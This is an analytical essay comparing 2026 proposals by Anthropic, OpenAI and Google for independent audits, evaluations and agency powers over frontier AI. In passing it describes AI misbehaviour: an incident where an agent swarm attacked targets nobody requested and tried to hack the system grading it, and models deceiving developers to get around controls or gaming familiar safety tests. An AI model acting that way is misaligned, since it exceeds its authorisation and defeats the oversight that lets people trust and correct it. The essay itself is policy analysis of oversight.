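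In June, Amodei argued for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Rules written then, he argued, might have created pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Disclosure would let everyone watch the risks develop and give legislators evidence for writing narrower rules later.

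Amodei argued that that moment arrived with Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities showed a real potential to disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting autonomously shortly after. Disclosure is a weak protection against such dangers, because a company can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway.

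Mythos is good evidence about cyberattacks, but on biology and loss of control the essay relies mostly on forecasts. In 2024 Amodei had believed that legislators should wait until a risk had taken shape, and of these risks only cyberattacks clearly had. He now argued against waiting because Congress can take several years to act, and he thought governments' first moves were already at least a year behind the technology. This is a sensible reason to legislate for all the risks together, but Congress was just as slow in 2024, when Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion.

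Mythos also did not settle the other doubt from 2024, about whether anyone knew how to test models well. Anthropic now proposed to require evaluation while the evaluation field was still growing.

Amodei modelled his proposed regime on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. He compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He argued that frontier models should therefore have to pass technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. He added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

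### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) addressed its proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, mainly to the US federal government. The first part sets out duties for developers, and the second covers ways for society to withstand biological and cyber attacks.

The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The usual American compute threshold is ten times higher and would probably have missed Anthropic's own models. The financial tests leave out universities and most start-ups. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

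Developers would have to assess four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three

Anthropic chose these risks because it considers them severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. Its list is narrower than the one in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which also names chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

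Each developer would publish a safety framework, follow it and certify its compliance every year. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also publish a system card, summarising a model's tests, abilities and limits, whenever it released a model that was materially more dangerous than its predecessors or less well protected. It would report critical incidents to the agency within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's weights and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

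Within six months of the law's enactment, and regularly after that, each developer would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would examine the models, gather information about safeguards and form its own view of the four risks. It would then publish a review of the developer's risk report, saying whether it disagreed with any key claim, especially about the level of risk. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets and national security, but the developer generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

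The proposed law combines outside testing with a review of the risk report, and much of it closely follows the external review procedure in Anthropic's own policy. But Anthropic was asking Congress to require more of it than it had promised to do voluntarily. The main difference is that evaluators would conduct reviews regularly, whether or not a model could accelerate AI research and however little the developer had redacted.

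The access provisions are too vague. The framework doesn't give evaluators the right to fine-tune a model, which Anthropic had recommended in 2023, or to use a version without safeguards, although its security rules assume that some evaluators will have such versions. An evaluator who met resistance could at least report it publicly, and the agency could treat inadequate access as a violation.

The framework is also looser than Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies. Airlines can't carry passengers in an aircraft until the FAA has certified its design, whereas Anthropic's text requires regular evaluations but not one before each release. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report in January and an evaluator reviews it in February. In March the developer could release a much stronger model with a system card that it wrote itself, and the next full review might not come until after the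 July report. An agency could close this gap by rule, but that would slow releases.

Anthropic admitted that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It proposed to develop one through standards, possible licensing, and public or pooled funding. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, it proposed ratings and some random assignment. It also wanted the government to build its own capacity to evaluate, which might eventually supplement or replace private evaluators.

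### Powers for an agency, and limits on them

Anthropic firmly recommended civil penalties for developers that skip required evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or fail to report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic was more tentative about blocking dangerous deployments. It said there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter them, but offered legislators a set of options and said they could start with a lighter version. Amodei's essay argued more directly that the government should have the power to block them.

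Under the main option, an agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews, and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a sound evaluation.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

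If the agency found a violation, it could seek fines for deploying models without adequately reducing their risks. It could also bar the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict the use of models already on the market.

Anthropic suggested several protections against overreach, which legislators could combine as they chose. They could require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it, with a fast track or temporary measures when a catastrophe seemed imminent. They could also limit the agency to the listed violations and bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers should be able to challenge its remedies quickly in court. Anthropic had an obvious stake in these protections, since that month's export controls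 applied to two of its models.

Limiting the agency to the listed violations would stop an official from punishing a disfavoured company on a pretext, but it could also keep an official with good evidence from acting. If CAISI's testers found a dangerous ability that the private evaluator had missed, the agency could not act on that finding alone. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. Having CAISI serve as the evaluator would solve this, which is a good reason to build the government capacity that Anthropic wanted.

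Developers would also have a reason to play down their own findings, because an honest admission of significant risk is itself one of the four violations. Anthropic has experienced similar pressure under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which implied that it would pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite wrote that this created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but did not think it had led to unreasonable decisions. An independent evaluator is the natural check on such pressure, provided it is competent enough to notice when a developer's conclusion is too convenient.

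The framework would leave state laws in place unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace state law only for specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing or evaluator licensing. Compliance would not protect a developer from liability under state law.

### Evaluators inside the company

Three months later, in September, Amodei wanted outsiders to see much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, both about what happens before a model reaches the public. First, AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei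 feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

A twice-yearly risk report is a slow way to find such problems. Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

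Amodei (2026) published the fullest version of the plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by which time Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but outlines a law with five elements. Parekh (2026) describes them in some detail in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. The table compares the five elements with the June framework.

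| | June framework | November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every six months, with a system card for major releases | Every time a frontier model starts training or internal use |
| Role of outsiders | Evaluators examine models and review risk reports | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators embedded in the company |
| What the authorities could stop | Deployment | Releases and internal training |
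| Using AI to build better AI | A risk to assess | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next |
| Growth in capability | No limit | Thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up |

Extending audits to internal training is probably the biggest change. An audit at release comes too late if a model escapes control while the company's own researchers are using it. But a mistaken finding would then do more harm, since it could stop a company's research as well as a product. There is also a risk that embedded evaluators, who work beside a company's staff every day, may come to share their assumptions, a difficulty bank regulators have long faced.

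Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. Parekh reports that the company would not use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training, that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 Anthropic adopted. A company that fears falling behind may well accept a longer wait only if its competitors have to wait too, which is the usual argument for a mandate.

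Amodei again opposed broad federal override of state laws and any weakening of liability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised Anthropic's 2024 proposals as too weak, strongly agreed with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). But Mowshowitz still considered the company's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

### Self-interest, open weights and weaker promises

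Other critics suspected the company's motives. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) said the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

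Karpf's question is a stronger objection to letting chief executives set the pace of AI than to the June framework, which would give evaluators, an agency and perhaps the courts a say. The rules would not apply to small companies. A power to block would most burden the company with the most capable models, which would often be Anthropic if Karpf is right about the race.

Anthropic might still gain an advantage over other large companies. It already publishes risk reports and has a review procedure much like the one it wants in law, so a rival without either would have more to change. Those changes would probably be a modest cost for a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the November plan, according to Parekh, so investors apparently didn't see it as a serious burden. But the rise doesn't show that they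 expected the rules to hurt competitors.

The concern about open-weight developers is harder to answer. The June framework sets no separate duties for them, and Anthropic could fairly reply that it wants the same standards for all equally capable models and exempts small developers. But one of the framework's remedies, restricting access to a model already in use, works only if the developer still controls that access, and a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An evaluation of an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release, when the framework doesn't require one. Requiring it then would make the law more effective but also increase the burden on open-weight developers.

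Anthropic had also loosened its own commitments before it called for a law. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3 moved the most ambitious measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe. Some conditional commitments remained, such as delaying a highly capable model if Anthropic had a clear lead and could not yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained.

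In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new risk reports still relied largely on self-reporting. But on balance they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep in practice.

Refusing to take on a burden alone is consistent with asking for a law that imposes it on everyone. If Anthropic is right that competition makes unilateral promises unreliable, its own promises are unreliable too, including its offer to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic can revise its policy with its board's approval after consulting the trust, and it did so five times between February and July 2026, counting version 3.

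## OpenAI's support for audits without a power to block

In June 2026, eight days before Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI proposed that the government evaluate the most capable AI models before their release. This was stricter on timing than Anthropic's framework, which requires regular evaluations but not one before each release. OpenAI's proposal was much weaker on consequences, because a developer could release its model whatever the government found. Three years earlier, OpenAI had supported licences that an agency could revoke but had sounded less sure about audits.

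### Licences before audits

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. Finally, he said, "I would require independent audits", in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would judge whether a model met the standards.

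This proposal combined a mandate with a power to block. But Altman told another senator, Mazie Hirono, that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), not for what models could do in 2023. He thought getting there might take a long time. So the scheme would have put little immediate burden on OpenAI's products.

His written evidence for the same hearing was more cautious. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said it was vital that companies test their models internally and externally before release. To ensure this, he suggested that the government "consider" licensing or registration above a capability threshold. Registration can require a company only to tell the government that a model exists. Altman did not ask for compulsory audits there, although the government could have made external testing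 a condition of a licence.

A month later OpenAI answered the same NTIA request that had led Anthropic to recommend mandatory external red teaming. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supports registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and compares this with air travel, drug manufacturing and banking, where licences are normal. It also raises the possibility of licensing the companies that supply the computing power. On third-party audits, OpenAI wrote only that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable". It did not ask the government to require them, and it pointed out that one team inside a company can independently test another team's model.

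OpenAI listed several unsettled questions about outside audits: how to choose auditors with the right expertise and incentives, what standard to hold a company to, and how to account for a model that changes after the audit. These were fair questions, but a licensing agency would face the last two as well, so they don't explain why OpenAI was more willing to endorse licences than audits. Timing may have mattered, since the licences would apply to future models, while audits could have started almost at once.

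### From federal rules to voluntary ones

In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because it has the intelligence agencies and the expertise on weapons. He said that if states competed for the few qualified people, they would spread that expertise too thinly. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

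The letter contains nothing about audits, even though the bill would have required one every year. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener exaggerated slightly, since Kwon objected to having state agencies enforce companies' safety protocols. But this objection was about who would regulate, so Kwon would presumably have needed a different argument against the same audit in a federal bill.

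OpenAI's next major statement was a set of proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, which Lehane (2025), then its vice president for global affairs, sent in March 2025. The proposals did not ask for that federal bill. Under them, the government would work with AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and could offer them testing facilities on secure federal premises. In return, participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as an example of such rules. His regulatory proposals included no duty to undergo an audit.

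Lehane's main reason was competition with China. He wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that America's lead was narrow, and that the 781 AI bills already before state legislatures that year could slow American companies down. In the 2024 letter, Kwon had opposed a state mandate because he considered regulation a federal job, but under Lehane's plan the federal government would have regulated only companies that volunteered. Altman made a similar argument in the Senate that May. Fortune (2025) contrasted his call for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier.

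### The June 2026 blueprint

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI again called for compulsory scrutiny. It was now worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It reported early signs of this in existing models and wrote that the world needed more than voluntary commitments.

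The blueprint provides for three outside checks.

| | Compliance audit | Evaluation before release | Technical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A third party that the developer retains | CAISI | Organisations that CAISI certifies |
| What it covers | The safety framework, internal controls and governance | The model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk | Progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful internal models, security and monitoring |
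| When | Every year | Before public release, once CAISI has the capacity | Periodically |
| Who receives the findings | Not specified | The public, from the developer | CAISI |

The compliance audit would apply to "large" frontier developers, a term OpenAI did not define. OpenAI wanted common standards so that one audit could satisfy several jurisdictions.

The evaluation by CAISI, the most ambitious part, would be compulsory for the most capable models, and the law would set how much a model must change before it needs evaluating again. But the duty would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would then have to meet a legal deadline, whose length OpenAI left open. If it missed the deadline for lack of people, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

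Both conditions address understaffing at CAISI. One postpones the duty until CAISI is ready, and the other lifts it whenever CAISI falls behind. OpenAI did not propose who would decide that CAISI was ready. If Congress lost interest, it could therefore weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting to repeal it.

The evaluations cover only models intended for public release, but a company may use a more powerful model internally for months. In the periodic technical assessments, assessors would examine such internal uses and report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether the country needed further safeguards. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to give grants to new assessment organisations.

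CAISI could recommend changes to a model but was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. It would face penalties for breaking its transparency, reporting and safety obligations, and would remain liable for severe harms. OpenAI now opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, although it had requested liability protection in 2025. Federal agencies would also have to avoid unevaluated frontier models, but the rule would not require a model to pass its evaluation.

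The blueprint would require developers to implement "appropriate safeguards", but OpenAI did not address whether a company would break this duty by releasing a model after ignoring CAISI's advice. A regulator might argue that it would, and if courts agreed, the advice would carry legal weight.

Finally, federal law would replace state laws on the same frontier risks, including laws like Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI had supported and wanted Congress to build on. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," states try out rules first, and Congress then adopts the ones that work into a single national framework. States would keep their powers over other matters, such as youth protection and electricity.

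Altman was in Washington that week to promote the same ideas. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman asked lawmakers for more testing money and more scientists at the Commerce Department, and urged them to reject any requirement for government approval before release. The blueprint would make the examination compulsory but let the company disregard the result, so Stanciuc is only half right to read the visit as an attempt to keep the White House's new review process voluntary.

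### The case for evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's most principled argument is that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules for AI. CAISI would supply the facts, and elected officials would use them to decide whether to add safeguards or slow development. An official who could stop any release would hold great power over a technology that more than a billion people use, and might use that power against a company the government disliked.

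That danger is real, but the argument doesn't support OpenAI's conclusion. If CAISI recommends a fix and the developer refuses, a private company acting alone makes the final decision. It would be at least as democratic for Congress to let CAISI do the measuring and to limit any veto with protections like those Anthropic suggested, such as a fixed list of grounds and a quick appeal to a court.

OpenAI also wanted to protect iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in many small steps. Altman had defended it at the 2023 hearing because he thought it would go badly if a company built a very powerful system in secret and released it all at once. Gradual release lets people find a system's faults and gives institutions time to adapt. If a company improved its model every month and each approval took 30 days, it would either stay a version behind or save its improvements for one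 large release, the kind of jump Altman warned about.

This is a good reason to exempt small updates, which the blueprint already does through its thresholds for re-evaluation. With those thresholds, a veto over major new models would have much smaller drawbacks. Altman's defence also applied to systems that were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". It is harder to apply to a model that could help with a biological attack on the day of its release, since nobody can learn from that mistake without serious harm.

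OpenAI is most persuasive about staffing. An office with a veto but too few experts would either pass models it had barely examined or delay safe ones. OpenAI wanted Congress first to make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it classified computing and help from the national security agencies. New duties would follow gradually. This is a reason to delay a power to block, but not to rule one out for a fully staffed CAISI, as the blueprint does. OpenAI did add that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer.

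### Missing methods and assessors

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) goes through each provision and asks what Congress would have to build to make the plan work.

There is no agreed way yet to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model, the two dangers that most concern OpenAI. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint leaves undefined. Khan warns that definitions can take years, citing a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the United States still had not settled which incidents companies must report under it.

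OpenAI had conceded most of this. It asked CAISI to develop the missing methods, certify assessors and help fund them, and it made the evaluation duty wait until CAISI was ready. Some of the work could start soon. CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, and Khan considers the transparency and whistleblower rules fairly easy to write because good templates exist. The annual compliance audit does not wait for CAISI, even though it needs auditors too. OpenAI could reply that checking records against a framework is easier than measuring self-improvement. That is true, but the compliance audit, while the easiest check to staff, is also the least likely to reveal a dangerous model.

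Khan's criticism is strongest on timing. Congress can override state laws with one sentence in a bill, but the methods and assessors needed for a federal system will take years to develop. If the same bill created that system and overrode state laws, those laws could disappear long before the system worked. OpenAI wrote that the override should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean when the president signs the bill or when CAISI completes its first evaluations. Congress could remove most of this risk by delaying the override until CAISI completes those evaluations.

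The missed-deadline rule is harder to fix without changing what OpenAI wanted. Khan calls the evaluation a "mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", which would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI can evaluate two models at a time and four companies finish new ones in the same month, two models could reach the public unexamined, and which two might depend on CAISI's workload rather than on how dangerous the models are. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. That seems a sensible compromise, since it would give CAISI a chance to finish without letting it delay a release forever.

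More money would help CAISI, though perhaps less than expected. Khan reads a House draft from the same week as implying about $100 million a year for the agency. Running tests needs far less computing power than training a model, so experts are harder to get than computing power, and AI companies can pay them much more than CAISI can. Many of those experts will have worked at the companies that CAISI evaluates, and Khan notes that the blueprint has no conflict-of-interest rules for them.

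CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement with the frontier companies, partly from data they supply. Khan fears that this would let the companies shape the definition of a dangerous model, even if CAISI signed the final document. Some cooperation is unavoidable because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

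Khan also questions why OpenAI wanted private assessors at all. The government uses private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess these developers directly, without taking a fee from them and with easier access to classified information. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might become necessary as models and internal uses multiply.

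Zvi Mowshowitz was friendlier to the plan than he had been to Anthropic's in 2024. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* he called it "a highly reasonable document", but he worried that officials might not enforce the law, that fines of a million dollars would mean little to these companies, and that Congress might never act again after overriding the states. He thought that if an evaluation came back "flashing red", the executive branch would step in with or without specific authority, and the major laboratories would cooperate.

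Later that month, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which suggests that he was right about its willingness to act. But this weakens the case for leaving a veto out of the law, because the government could still block companies without following a regular procedure.

### After June: limits without a regulator's veto

OpenAI later went further in its statements on when AI development should stop. On 1 July Altman proposed a new international forum in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and describes access to frontier models and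 markets as the way to secure compliance.

Losing access to a market is a serious penalty, stronger than any in the June blueprint. A forum that could impose it could make some releases commercially pointless. But exclusion works best against countries and companies that need American technology. It would do less to restrain an American laboratory that already has a frontier model, unless the American government agreed to close its own market to it.

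In September OpenAI became more willing to support bills proposed by others. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities and for governments to set shared safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop". He wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Lehane said that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills after a recent jump in capabilities.

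He did not ask for a government power to block. He referred readers back to the blueprint, which rules out such a power, for the details of a federal law. But he also wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar, even if OpenAI would have designed it differently. That leaves room for OpenAI to accept a bill that includes a power to block.

OpenAI did accept such barriers inside the company. Lehane reported that its Astra model had to go through an alignment evaluation, a check for behaviour that defies its developers' intentions, before wider internal use. He also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe. Six days later, *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman would not wait for Congress before slowing down. OpenAI therefore agreed that an evaluation should sometimes stop a model, but not that a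 regulator should be able to make that decision for it.

The proposal of 30 November sounds closest to a change of position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system in which AI laboratories would agree on the limits and need safeguards before each step up.

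Such an agreement would put a condition on progress itself, and it could stop a model that the June blueprint would allow. But it would bind only the laboratories that signed it, while a power to block would also apply to a company that refused.

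## Google's proposal for an industry-funded standards body

In June 2026, the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI published their plans for a federal law, Google proposed a private organisation to set and enforce safety standards for frontier AI. The AI companies would fund it and a government agency would supervise it. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a bolder version in which a frontier model would eventually have to pass the organisation's tests before its developer could release it in the United States.

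Google had earlier been wary of new regulators. In its 2023 comment to the NTIA, it favoured a "hub-and-spoke" approach over a "Department of AI". Under this approach, NIST would advise the agencies that already oversee fields such as health and finance. OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, had just asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In its 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models and warned against disclosure requirements broad enough to expose trade secrets.

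### What FARO would do

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) still proposes governing everyday uses of AI, such as chatbots, through existing laws with some amendments. Only frontier models would come under a new institution, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). FARO would be a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for that industry under government supervision. The best-known American example is FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google's examples also include the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid, the state bar associations and, somewhat loosely, the American Medical Association, a professional association that does not license doctors.

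A company would become a member of FARO once it had developed a frontier model. FARO would maintain standards for building, testing and deploying such models, and would check companies' safety and security practices before a launch. It could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions that Google left open. The supervising agency could be the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. National security agencies would continue to get early access to some models.

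Google considers training compute a poor measure of danger but would accept 10²⁶ operations as a temporary threshold. By Epoch AI's May estimates, that threshold would have excluded Google's own models. NIST or FARO would then "promptly" replace it with a standard based on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That standard omits loss of control, which Anthropic and OpenAI both treated as a central danger in the same month.

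Audits would be introduced in two stages. At first, developers would hire an independent auditor once a year for a "procedural" audit, which would check whether the developer had complied with its own safety framework. Google expected established professional audit firms to do this work. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model appropriately. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit the models themselves to "substantive" audits.

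Google wanted three protections for audited companies. Auditors would see predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, in which developers summarise a model's tests and limits. Companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report. The final report would go to FARO confidentially.

These protections would weaken the audit considerably. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological test before every major release, and the developer skips one in March. An auditor who sees only the standard documents may never notice. If the auditor notices in November, the developer can run the test and promise to do better before the report is final, and customers might never learn that they used the model for eight months before that test was run. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would reduce both problems through wider access for auditors and a published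 summary.

Some of this is reasonable, because auditors make mistakes that a company can correct, and nobody should publish the details of an unfixed security flaw. But a public summary could leave those details out. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) asks for such summaries, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets, and for a board with a public-interest majority. He also objects that Google wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". He argues that if speed is a national priority, a company's release schedule can quietly become part of the national interest, and a regulator that wants more evidence looks like an obstacle.

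### Where Hassabis went further

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued that a commercial and geopolitical race was making AI advance faster than anyone's understanding of it. He too proposed a mostly industry-funded body modelled on FINRA. His Standards Body would examine models from the start, whereas FARO would begin with paperwork.

The body would first choose benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks) and set a threshold on each. A model that scored high enough would count as frontier, regardless of its compute, its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Its developer would then voluntarily share it with the body for review "up to 30 days before release". That wording makes 30 days the maximum notice, so a developer could hand over its model two days before launch and still be taking part. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), however,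 describes the 30 days as a minimum.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas. They would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards, so Hassabis addressed some of the loss-of-control risk that the company's paper left out. The body would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter.

At first the body would write the tests in consultation with the developers. Eventually it would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers could not see beforehand. Held-out tests help because a developer can train a model, even unintentionally, to do well on a known test without making it safer. For example, a model might learn to refuse the 200 dangerous questions in a familiar test but still answer them when they are reworded. The body would also work with the government to build a field of third-party auditors, who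 would help with the assessments and devise new ones.

Hassabis wrote that after the trial period, once the protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the American market. This would create a power to block deployment, which OpenAI had ruled out a month earlier.

| | Google's paper, June 2026 | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
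| What makes a model frontier | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a capability standard | Benchmark thresholds from the start |
| Check before release | The developer attests that it followed its framework | The body reviews the model, voluntarily at first |
| Role of private auditors | Annual compliance audits, with audits of models later | Help with testing models and designing tests |
| Eventual duty | Developers "could be required" to submit models to audit | Models must pass in order to enter the US market |
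| Slowing development | Not proposed | The body could coordinate a slowdown |

The essay is weaker than the paper in that it proposes no regular audit of whether a company keeps its promises. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, who had insisted on outside evaluators in the European Code, called for independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards. Google's annual audit would partly fill that gap if its results were less secret.

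It is also unclear how far the essay represents Google's position. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes it as a personal manifesto. In his interview with Axios, Hassabis said he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Google's paper contains no commitment to such a majority.

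### The case for a private body

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended FARO in late July on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), a podcast about AI and law. He first argued that an industry-funded body could hire computer scientists at market rates, which a government office cannot. CAISI's trouble keeping a director supports his argument. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned that month after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A private body could hire someone like Burns, although it would need rules to handle the conflict of interest.

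Walker also argued that a private body could keep up with the technology. Models improve every few months, while a test in a statute may stay there for years. Quarterly revisions of the kind Hassabis proposed would be nearly impossible for Congress and difficult for an agency with a formal rulemaking process. This is a strong argument against putting specific tests into law, but a weaker one for a private body, since Congress could impose a general duty and let an agency with flexible procedures choose the tests.

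His third argument was that people don't yet agree on the standards. "What does good look like for these tools?" he asked. Trying the tests voluntarily would show which ones work before anyone's product depends on them. This is probably the best reason for Hassabis's two stages, but it applies only to tests of models. A compliance audit doesn't need an agreed benchmark for biological risk, so Congress could require Google's first-stage audit immediately.

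Kevin Frazier, the host, asked whether the recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face called for something more drastic. Walker replied that FARO would complement classified government testing and that the aim was to build safe models in the first place. That doesn't fully answer the question. Both versions of the plan put their main check just before public release, so it could miss a model that does harm while its developer is still using it internally.

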